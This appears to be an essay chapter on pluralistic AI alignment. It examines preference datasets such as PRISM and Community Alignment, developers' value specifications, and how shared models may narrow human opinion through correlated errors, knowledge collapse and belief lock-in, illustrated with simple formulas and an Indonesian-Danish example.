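For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to discuss values or controversial issues in some conversations. They scored replies to their opening message from up to four models. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations. All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

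The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places when only participants from Asia counted, and a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among those from Africa. Kirk and colleagues also had random panels pick the model they rated highest, then checked how others had rated it. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans tended to pick models that suited the American sample better overall but suited non-white participants worse.

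No model was the favourite of more than 45 percent of the Americans who saw it, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The conclusion is sensible, but the figure supports it less than it seems to. People chose among four replies, so a model would be the favourite 25 percent of the time by chance, and some of their disagreement was about formatting and refusals rather than values.

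*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied values by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and picked the best of four answers to each. One answer was Llama's default. For most requests, two of the others represented opposite ends of one of two value scales, and the third was balanced. One scale runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

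In every country, people's average choices centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely in English, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell. Every model's answers fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner, which held only 41 percent of people's scores. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

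Some of the human spread is probably noise. About 42 of the 60 requests concerned these two scales, so if the requests were evenly divided, each participant answered roughly seven per scale. Someone who picked at random among the three written answers would get an average with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and could easily look like a traditionalist. The researchers averaged each model over three times as many requests, which reduces the noise. The difference in spread between humans and models is therefore exaggerated, but noise can't explain why all 21 models lean towards the same corner.

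The answers offered to raters covered a narrow range of values. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average and a survival-oriented one 30 percent. Asking the model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised those figures to 60 and 53 percent.

The difference also affected training. Zhang and colleagues used a judge model to pick whichever answer better fitted a given value, such as tradition, and trained other models on its choices. When the answers were written independently, even by 21 different models, the trained models beat their untrained versions on that value little more often than chance. When the answers were deliberately varied, the trained models won roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. The same judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows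 that models can learn such preferences, but not that people who value tradition would like the trained models' answers.

Zhang and colleagues then collected the Community Alignment dataset this way. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66 percent are in languages other than English, compared with 1 percent in PRISM and none in an older, widely used dataset from Anthropic. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see disagreement that a single rating would hide.

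But the French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi versions of the survey were professional translations from English, and the scales came from existing research on world values. Answers that range from tradition to self-expression might still contain nothing about *malu*. India was also the only Asian country included. Broader ratings of this kind can correct a model's bias on questions the researchers thought to ask.

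### One question in two countries

Better data don't determine how a model should handle disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three ways for a model to be pluralistic. To compare them, suppose for illustration that 70 percent of Indonesians and 15 percent of Danes answer yes to the question "Is it wrong to put an ageing parent in a care home?"

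An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. The answers users see depend a good deal on which population this means. If a view needs the support of a fifth of the user's own country, Indonesians see both sides and Danes never hear that it is wrong. If it needs the support of a fifth of the two countries' combined population, both get the same answer. That shared answer would broaden what each reader considers, though it could still make the two countries more alike.

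This kind of pluralism is relatively close to what chatbots already do. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have suggested that ordinary training is compatible with it because long answers typically include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for training one small model to do this deliberately. An earlier system needed several models for different communities and another to summarize their answers. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance. A list of perspectives can also leave out how Indonesians would put the matter, for example that the family would feel *malu* before the neighbours.

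A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. A Dane could ask how a devout Javanese family would see the care home, and an Indonesian could ask for the view of a nurse in Copenhagen. This serves curious people well, but most people won't specify a perspective, and the difficulty is deciding how the model should answer them. If the developer steers by language, so that anyone writing in Indonesian gets the majority view of Indonesians, the student who wants to leave home will get the same opinion her elders hold.

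*MET* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a recent attempt at steering, adapted moral dilemmas from English into five other languages instead of translating them. For Korean readers, Amazon might become Naver, a Korean company. Models picked the moral considerations most relevant to each case from a list of 37, such as duties or harms, and then reasoned in the user's language. Combined with extra training, this method raised scores by an average of 3.7 points for three small models, and by 12.9 points for one of them in Malay, a close relative of Indonesian.

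The correct answer in these dilemmas depends on a description of a character's values. The scores therefore measure how well a model can reason from values it is given, which is part of steerability, but not whether it knows what Malay speakers value without being told.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the target population would. In this example it would answer "wrong" in 70 percent of Indonesian conversations and 15 percent of Danish ones. This preserves the difference between the countries exactly, which is what a researcher wants from a simulated survey. It is an odd way to give advice, though, because the answer a worried daughter gets depends on chance. The match also disappears if the developer chooses the wrong population. If the developer pooled the two countries at equal weight, the model would answer "wrong" 42.5 percent of the time in both.

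No single kind of pluralism suits every use. For advice, the best default seems to be presenting a range of reasonable views, including some from outside the user's country, and letting users ask for a particular perspective. Matching the distribution of views in a population is more useful for checking the developer's data than for answering questions.

### What developers say they aim at

OpenAI sets out its alignment target in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2026 version has five basic values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

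OpenAI's Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, companies that build on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct them within the limits set by both. In Gabriel's terms, this alignment aims mostly at expressed intentions, with limits that come from values.

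This approach helps the student with her excuse and the neighbourhood head with his reminder, which is a reasonable way to live with pluralism. It works less well when someone asks what is right. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", but the student and the neighbourhood head disagree about which norms are relevant. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves. Many pluralists would endorse that aim, but it is not neutral between someone who puts her own choice first and someone who puts her family first.

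In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases, which must include most disputes between cultures. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not fully follow the new version.

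Anthropic relies more on a description of character. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it says directly shapes Claude's behaviour (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and is written mainly for Claude to read. Several Claude models contributed to it, along with many people, so the values of existing models may already have had some influence on the alignment target for later ones.

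Anthropic has also studied what its models do. *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations and reduced the thousands of values Claude expressed to four scales, one of which contrasts values such as emotional warmth with values such as rigour. These scales can show that Claude is warmer in one language than in another, but researchers would have to ask the speakers of a language whether that suits them.

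Both companies are American and publish these documents in English. If Anna Wierzbicka is right that words such as "fair" carry assumptions peculiar to English, a model can learn those assumptions from the principles it is trained on as well as from the ratings.

Some countries are building their own models. Singapore's SEA-LION project covers the languages of Southeast Asia. In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat and the technology group GoTo launched Sahabat-AI in 2024. Its first versions built on open models from Google and Meta, so some of the original models' tendencies may have survived further training. The Swiss model Apertus, by contrast, was multilingual from the start.

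Local control makes it easier to recruit local raters and to write guidelines in Indonesian. Developers must still choose whose values to aim at, because Indonesians disagree with one another about *gotong royong*, and the state has an interest in which view the model teaches. An official model that taught everyone the government's version could make Indonesians more alike while keeping Indonesia different from Denmark.

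### The circularity problem

All these approaches assume that people's values exist before the model and that developers can measure them. If people's views shift towards the model's answers, the next measurement will partly record the model's influence.

Suppose that two equally large groups support a policy at 20 and 80 percent. A developer surveys everybody and trains a model to answer at the average, 50. After a round of use, each group has moved a tenth of the way towards the model, to 23 and 77 percent. The developer surveys them again, finds the average still at 50, and trains the next model to match. The gap after n rounds is:

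gap = 60 × 0.9ⁿ

After ten rounds the gap between the groups is about 21 points, with one at 39.5 percent and the other at 60.5 percent. The model has matched the average exactly in every round, so a developer who checks only the average will not notice that two thirds of the disagreement has disappeared.

The check is even more misleading if the first survey was biased. Suppose the developer always gives the second group four times the weight of the first. The model then answers at 68 percent, which is 18 points above the true average. With the same movement, the groups reach about 51 and 72 percent after ten rounds, and the true average rises to almost 62. The model's alignment appears to have improved because its error has shrunk from 18 points to about 6, but the error shrank only because people moved towards the model's answer, which stayed the same.

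Nobody has shown that this is happening. The example makes two unestablished assumptions, that everyone moves the same fraction of the way and that nothing fades between rounds. Real training also relies more on ratings of answers than on surveys of opinion. And a narrowing gap isn't necessarily bad. The example shows only that we can't tell from a match between a model and its users whether the model learned their values or they adopted the model's.

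*Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied a different setting, decisions in organizations. In one domain, models that differed widely in how well they followed the intended process still reached similarly accurate decisions. This makes the match look weaker still, because a model can agree with people for reasons they would reject.

Gabriel comes close to the problem when he warns that people adapt their preferences to what they have. He also proposes that shared principles should be stable, meaning that people still endorse them after seeing them in practice. Circularity weakens that test, because people who endorse the principles after using a model for ten years may do so because the model influenced them.

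### Ways out of the circle

Alignment could instead use views that people recorded before they had used a language model. International surveys of values go back decades, but most good preference data is too recent. By the time Kirk and colleagues collected the PRISM dataset in late 2023, 84 percent of their participants had used a language model, either directly or through another product.

Old records would at least reveal the change, but they would not necessarily prevent it. If the developer in the example froze the target at the original average of 50 percent, the groups would converge as before. To keep the gap at 60 points, the developer would have to set the target at 20 percent for one group and 80 percent for the other. This would preserve the difference between the groups, but dissenters in each group would hear from the model what their neighbours already think. It would also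 hold people to old opinions, some of which they may have had good reason to abandon. For example, a model tied to surveys from 1980 would be a poor guide to what people in most countries now think about homosexuality.

Another reply is to aim at something more stable than preferences. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. Two sisters may disagree about the care home even though both look for signs that their mother still feels wanted. A model that learned this criterion could help each of them think without pushing either towards an average preference.

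Criteria may well change more slowly than opinions, but a model can still influence them. If a chatbot interviews people about their values, they may answer in words taken from its questions. An Indonesian who has spent years reading about confidence and boundaries may report those as her criteria and leave out her place among her neighbours.

Interests and human rights depend less on what users currently believe. A rule against helping to coerce someone doesn't weaken when users get used to coercion, so rights make a good outer limit. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be misinformed, harmful or adaptive. But rights leave most ordinary moral questions open, including those about the care home and the drains. On those questions, a model that gives the main reasons on each side, in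 that side's own terms, at least doesn't pull everyone towards one number. Developers could test with their existing users whether people who read such answers keep more of their differences.

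## Diversity and the correction of shared errors

People whose opinions have drifted towards a model's answers may also have lost the disagreement that would have shown them when they were wrong. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of such disagreement in *On Liberty*. He argued that a society that silences an opinion may be silencing a true one, and that even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the opposite. Most often, he thought, the prevailing and dissenting views each contain part of the truth, and only the dissenters can supply the part that the majority lacks.

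Mill's example was Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked civilization when most educated Europeans admired it. Mill thought the educated majority was nearer the truth on the whole. But Rousseau had noticed things they had overlooked, such as the value of a simple life and the damage that artificial manners do. A view can therefore be more mistaken than the majority's overall and still help correct some of the majority's errors.

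Mill's concern applies even though language models don't silence anyone, because he feared social pressure and custom as much as censorship. A view can't correct many errors if hardly anyone encounters it. Mill also wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them. A chatbot can list the usual objections to *gotong royong*, but it may leave out one that only a student who spends her Sundays clearing drains would think of.

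### Why a bad guess can improve an average

Suppose three neighbours estimate how many metres of drain they must clear. The correct answer is 100, and they guess 80, 110 and 120. The average of their guesses is 103.3, which is closer to the correct answer than any single guess.

A simple identity, which the social scientist Scott Page popularized as the diversity prediction theorem, shows why. Let T be the truth, xᵢ each person's guess, n the number of people and m their average guess. Each person's error has two parts:

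xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − m) + (m − T)

Squaring this gives (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − T) + (m − T)². When we average over everyone, the middle term disappears, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives:

(m − T)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

The group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. The neighbours' squared errors are 400, 100 and 400, which average 300. The variance of their guesses is 288.9, so the group's squared error is 300 − 288.9 = 11.1.

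Now suppose that the neighbour who guessed 80 asks a chatbot first and says 110 instead. The average individual error falls from 300 to 200, but the variance falls to 22.2, so the group's squared error rises to 177.8. The guess of 80 was as far off as the guess of 120 but in the other direction, so it partly offset the high guesses. A guess of 70 would have been further off than either of the other neighbours' guesses, yet it would have made the average exactly right, much as Rousseau's exaggerations helped his contemporaries.

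The theorem doesn't imply that every disagreement is useful. If the third neighbour had guessed 180 instead of 120, the variance would have been six times as large, but the individual errors would have grown by even more, so the group's squared error would have risen to 544. Variety helps much more when it comes from people noticing different things than when it comes from wild guessing.

### Counting independent judges

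In a large group, individual errors mostly cancel unless people tend to make the same ones. Suppose that n judges are equally accurate, that their errors average zero over many questions, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. If σ² is the variance of one judge's errors, the variance of the group's average is:

σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent judges would need to number only n* to do as well, since the variance of their average is σ²/n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

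n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.3, a thousand judges count as about 3.3 independent ones. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.33. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would raise the effective number for the same thousand judges to 9.9. So 280 million people who all learned about drains from the same source may judge less well than a small committee whose members learned in different ways.

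The formula covers errors that vary from question to question. If everyone always guesses 10 metres too high, averaging the guesses does not remove the error, and only someone without that bias can reveal it.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Averaging suits questions with a numerical answer, but people often solve problems by improving on one another's attempts. Hong and Page (2004) simulated this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, using 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is a program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries each step in turn, moves whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. The next solver continues from there, and the group finishes when no solver can improve the result.

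With step lengths up to 12, the ten individually best solvers averaged 92.56 as a group, while ten random solvers averaged 94.53. With lengths up to 20, the averages were 93.52 and 96.08. Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain the result, and concluded that "diversity trumps ability".

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem that diversity trumps ability is wrong as stated and trivial once repaired. It assumes, among other things, that no solver always finds the best answer and that some solver can improve on any other answer. It then compares a group large enough to contain every kind of solver with a group made up only of copies of the best one, a choice no employer faces. The copies all get stuck at the same answers, so the mixed group wins by assumption.

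Thompson reproduced the simulation but denied that diversity explained its result. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing two solvers' steps position by position. Groups that Thompson assembled to have the highest possible diversity on this measure did worse than the median random group.

That finding counts more against the measure than against the idea. The measure treats a solver with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, although the two get stuck at the same points. A group gets stuck only where none of its members' step lengths leads upwards, so the number of different lengths in the group matters. Thompson lists the ten best solvers from one run, which had 10 different step lengths between them, and a random group of ten, which had 19 of the possible 20. Variety in step lengths therefore probably did produce the result.

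The result may still not carry over to real problems. The values in the simulation are random, so a high value at one point doesn't help predict the values next to it, and the best solver is barely better than the worst. Where similar solutions have similar values, skill matters more and a group of experts can outperform a diverse one. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. This leaves the modest claim that a newcomer helps a stuck group by having a step that the others lack. Someone from another culture may or may not have such a step.

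### Sharing results too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that inquirers can also lose useful variety by sharing their results too widely. In his simulations, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one that is better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently looks better and sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone is connected to everyone, the group agrees quickly. But if the new treatment does badly at first by chance, they all see the bad results and drop it, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer connections, some scientists keep using it longer. These groups find the better treatment more reliably, but more slowly.

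A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the first trial of the new treatment is misleading 20 percent of the time. If one trial decides the matter for everyone, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone abandons the better treatment. If five isolated groups each run their own trial, the chance that all five abandon it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. However, patients in the groups with misleading trials get the worse treatment until those groups learn of the others' results.

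Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that the advantage of fewer connections is largely limited to hard problems, where the group is small or the two options are nearly equal. For easier problems, full communication does little harm and is faster. Questions about how to raise children or organize a neighbourhood are probably hard in this sense, because the results take years to appear and people disagree about how to interpret them. A chatbot that gives everyone the current consensus on such questions connects people more densely than any network of colleagues does.

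### Mistakes that models share

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may ask a second one. Similar answers to open-ended questions don't undermine this check if the answers are right, so how often models make the same mistakes is a more relevant measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

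Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because writers of exam questions try to include a tempting wrong answer, which would mislead people too. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with people. Whatever the cause, when two models on the first leaderboard are both wrong, a user who compares their answers has only a 40 percent chance of seeing them disagree.

Switching to another company's model gives limited protection against shared errors. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points. Accuracy made a larger difference. For two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression by Kim and colleagues implies agreement of about 74 percent. Some of that agreement may be an artefact. Accurate models mainly miss the hardest questions, and where the official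 answer is wrong, the leaderboard counts their agreement on the right answer as a shared mistake.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well people's résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. This let them measure the correlation of errors directly. It was about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies, which makes 20 models equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The true number of judges is probably somewhat higher, because any quirk in a human rating counts as an error that all the models share.

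In a simulated job market based on these ratings, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had chosen independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, since every firm was offering the same job. But when one model misjudges an applicant, another firm is much less likely to correct the mistake than if the firms judged independently.

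Shared mistakes also make models less reliable at grading each other. In the same study, models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves.

### Where scientists look

Errors also persist when nobody investigates the question that would reveal them. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, of which about 311,000 used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers each year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. But a batch of AI papers covered a range of topics 4.63 percent narrower than a batch of other papers, measured by the spread of their embeddings. Papers that cited the same AI paper were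 also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that the researchers worked in parallel with little exchange.

The researchers compared papers that use AI with papers that don't, but they describe the result as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so science as a whole may have kept its range or widened it. Any set of papers that share a method might cover fewer topics than the rest, so a fairer baseline would be papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy. "AI" here mostly means older techniques for finding patterns in data, and the results for the period since ChatGPT are preliminary.

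Hao and colleagues found that where scientists used AI depended mainly on the availability of data, and hardly at all on a topic's popularity or funding. This explanation is plausible whatever the exact size of the effect, because scientists with a powerful tool for analysing data will choose topics with plenty of it, and questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have little. Hao and colleagues' finding is also compatible with *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), which found that papers using AI were more novel on average, though the effect depended on how researchers used it. A hundred papers can each be new in their own way while all concerning the same protein database.

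### Knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models what happens if people rely on AI for so long that society loses the knowledge AI omits. It defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information that people have available and consider worth seeking. The model represents what there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In every round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the whole curve, so they have a reason to look for neglected ideas once they notice that these are valuable.

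Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge p and the truth q by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. In a version for separate categories of ideas, it is:

H(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

After nine generations, the distance from the truth was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson reports the last two distances as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

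These numbers depend heavily on how much the AI leaves out. In the main version, it supplies only what lies within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes over 40 percent of the curve. When it leaves out only what lies beyond two standard deviations, or about 5 percent, the effect is minimal. Faster learning about the value of rare ideas also reduces the damage.

The model's other crucial assumption is that each new generation takes existing public knowledge to be all there is to know. This makes losses build up over generations, whereas otherwise the edges of public knowledge would thin once and then stay as they are. Someone who grew up reading only "cooperation" would not think to look up *gotong royong*, even if every library still had the books. But real newcomers also have grandparents, archives and foreign friends, which the model leaves out.

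Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation, and people who make an effort to learn produce both. Suppose a young woman in Java quarrels with a neighbour. If she asks several older people for advice, she solves her problem and also adds a little to what the neighbourhood knows about quarrels. If a chatbot gives her equally good advice in a minute, she is better off, but the neighbourhood learns nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an early sign of this effect: activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow declined after programmers began asking chatbots instead.

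If AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge in this model falls to zero. A critique, *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), points out that this result depends on how strongly people cut back, which the researchers did not measure. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI generates some knowledge itself, general knowledge still collapses, but not to zero. In their model, better sharing of what people have learned always makes them better off and makes collapse less likely, which favours contact between communities.

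Both models are versions of an older puzzle, Rogers' paradox. Suppose learning something for yourself brings a benefit of 1 but takes effort worth 0.2, while copying takes no effort. At first copiers do better. But as more people copy, fewer check whether the knowledge still fits the world, so copied knowledge gets worse. Copying spreads until it too is worth only 0.8, and the population ends up no better off than if nobody had copied. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues found the same paradox in simulations where people copy an AI system that follows the population's average. It disappeared when people could override the AI and learn for themselves after its answer had failed. Users can do that when a rice recipe fails, but bad advice about a family quarrel may never fail clearly enough for anyone to notice.

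### Belief lock-in

Peterson's model is about ideas that go missing, while *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how a population could become certain of something false. In the latter model, people try to estimate a quantity, such as how many days drains can go uncleared before they flood. Each person makes their own observations, and an AI combines its users' beliefs and reports the result. The users then treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told it. A resident who has said that 30 days is safe gets an answer close to 30 and becomes more confident.

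Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated certainty and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. With N − 1 users, each round trip through the AI multiplies the group's existing certainty by:

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

If there are 100 users and both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25. Each trip returns a quarter of the certainty that went in, so the double-counting fades and new observations eventually bring everyone to the truth. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4. After five trips the factor is 1,024, and new observations arrive far too slowly to compete with early opinions that the group has counted repeatedly. Lock-in occurs whenever the product exceeds 1.

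With so many users, the condition is easy to meet if the weights stay the same as users are added. But if the AI averages its users' certainty instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. The theorem also proves only that the group won't settle on exactly the right value, so a "false" belief could be one that locks in at 30.1 days when the truth is 30, which is a very small error.

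The double-counting itself is realistic. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them in her own words. A reader or a chatbot searching the web may later treat the article as independent support for the list. Software that detects machine-written text would not help, because a person wrote the article. People copied one another's lists before chatbots existed, though it took more work.

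Evidence that lock-in is happening is weak. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority about four political and social topics, and their opinions on each topic converged near one extreme. But the same small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, simulated both the people and the authority, so the convergence could reflect the model's own tendencies.

They also analysed some 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. By their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages began to fall faster after each new version of the model. But over the whole period, it fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. A decline after an update also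 doesn't show that the new version had learned its users' opinions and was repeating them, since an update may change what people use the model for.

A variety of models might weaken the loop, as the title of *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests. But Kim and colleagues measured correlated errors among models, which is a reason to doubt whether today's models differ enough from one another.

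### What outsiders and newcomers know

Isolation helps a society judge independently, but it also lets local mistakes persist. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and nearly everyone whose opinion mattered to them did the same, so they could not correct one another's error. In the late nineteenth century, reformers such as Kang Youwei campaigned against the practice, and one of their arguments was that it looked bad to foreigners. Translation makes it easier for outsiders to see such a custom and for insiders to read what outsiders think of it.

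Translation also adds evidence that already exists in other languages. For *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity* (Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues, 2021), native speakers of 16 languages screened 419,679 non-English papers for tests of measures to protect wildlife. They found 1,234 relevant studies, compared with 4,412 in an English-language database built with the same criteria. These studies expanded the area of the world with any evidence by 25 percent. They also covered 217 bird species (a 32 percent increase), 64 mammals (9 percent) and 9 amphibians (5 percent) that had no study in English. One study in Japanese tested the relocation of the endangered Blakiston's fish owl, and one in Spanish tested whether guard dogs could reduce conflict between Patagonian herders and wild carnivores, including the endangered Andean mountain cat.

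In 10 of the 16 languages, the studies tended to have weaker designs than the English ones. Weaker evidence is still useful if readers give it the right weight. Suppose an English estimate has an error variance of 1 and an independent Japanese estimate has a variance of 4. A plain average of the two has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the English estimate alone. If the English estimate gets four fifths of the weight, the variance falls to 0.8, which is lower than that of either estimate alone. If nobody has studied a bird in English, weaker studies in other languages are the only evidence available.

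People who don't read English lose out as well. In *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) found that 35.6 percent of scientific documents on conservation published in 2014 were not in English, and that 54 percent of the directors of protected areas in Spain considered language a barrier. A director who can read a study in Spanish can use it, and can also point out that its method wouldn't work in her area. The 2021 study advised caution with machine translation, because a few critical errors can mislead a review of the evidence, and recommended that native speakers check the output. Machine translation has improved since then, but the advice is still sensible for the most important terms.

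Japanese researchers studied the owl because they had their own birds, journals and reasons to care about it. If they had all asked the same language model what to study, there might have been less Japanese research to translate.

### When contact is worth the loss

The formula for the effective number of judges can show when a shared source of advice does more good than harm. For a group of n people, the squared error of the average is:

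s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here s² is one person's average squared error and ρ is the correlation between people's errors. Suppose a chatbot halves s² from 100 to 50 but raises ρ from 0.1 to 0.3. The error of a group of three then falls from 40 to about 27, but the error of a group of a thousand rises from about 10 to 15. The chatbot makes no difference to a group of 11 and makes larger groups less accurate. In a very large group, it helps only if it reduces s² by a larger factor than it raises ρ.

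People are therefore right to use a chatbot for decisions that affect mainly themselves, such as how to treat a burn. The danger is in using one for questions that a society answers collectively, such as how to prepare for floods or what it owes its old people. Nobody has measured s² and ρ for such questions with and without a model, so we don't know whether current chatbots make the collective answers better or worse.

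Contact between communities follows a somewhat different rule, because independent views are useless to people who never hear them. Suppose that two large communities have each pooled their members' views, that each is left with a squared error of 10, and that the correlation between the two errors is r. If they now combine their judgments equally, the error is:

10 (1 + r)/2

If the communities' errors are independent, pooling their estimates reduces the error from 10 to 5. If translation and shared models raise the correlation r to 0.6, pooling reduces it only to 8. That is a loss for communities that already exchanged views, such as physicists in Geneva and Chicago, but an improvement from 10 to 8 for communities that could not read each other at all. With r at 0.6, contact would leave the latter worse off than isolation only if the models also added errors of their own that raised each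 community's error from 10 to more than 12.5.

Contact between communities helps most when a language barrier has kept them apart and each still has its own evidence and its own ways of finding more. If they already listened to one another, and a shared model mainly replaces their separate inquiries, contact does the most harm. The benefit can also shrink over time. The first translations between two isolated communities expose differences that built up over centuries, but later exchanges will reveal less if both sides then learn everything from the same model.

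These formulas assume there is a true answer. They don't apply where two genuine values conflict, because an average of mercy and justice is not more accurate than either. Mill's argument still applies there, because each side may notice something about the case that the other has missed.

People's views can stay largely independent if they form them before consulting a model or each other. Doctors can record a diagnosis before they read a model's. The head of the neighbourhood can ask every household to write down what it thinks is blocking the drains before anyone consults a chatbot or hears the neighbours' views. The full list can then be translated and sent to a town abroad that has had the same floods. If the households ask the chatbot first, the town will mostly receive the chatbot's answer, which it could have got by asking the chatbot itself.
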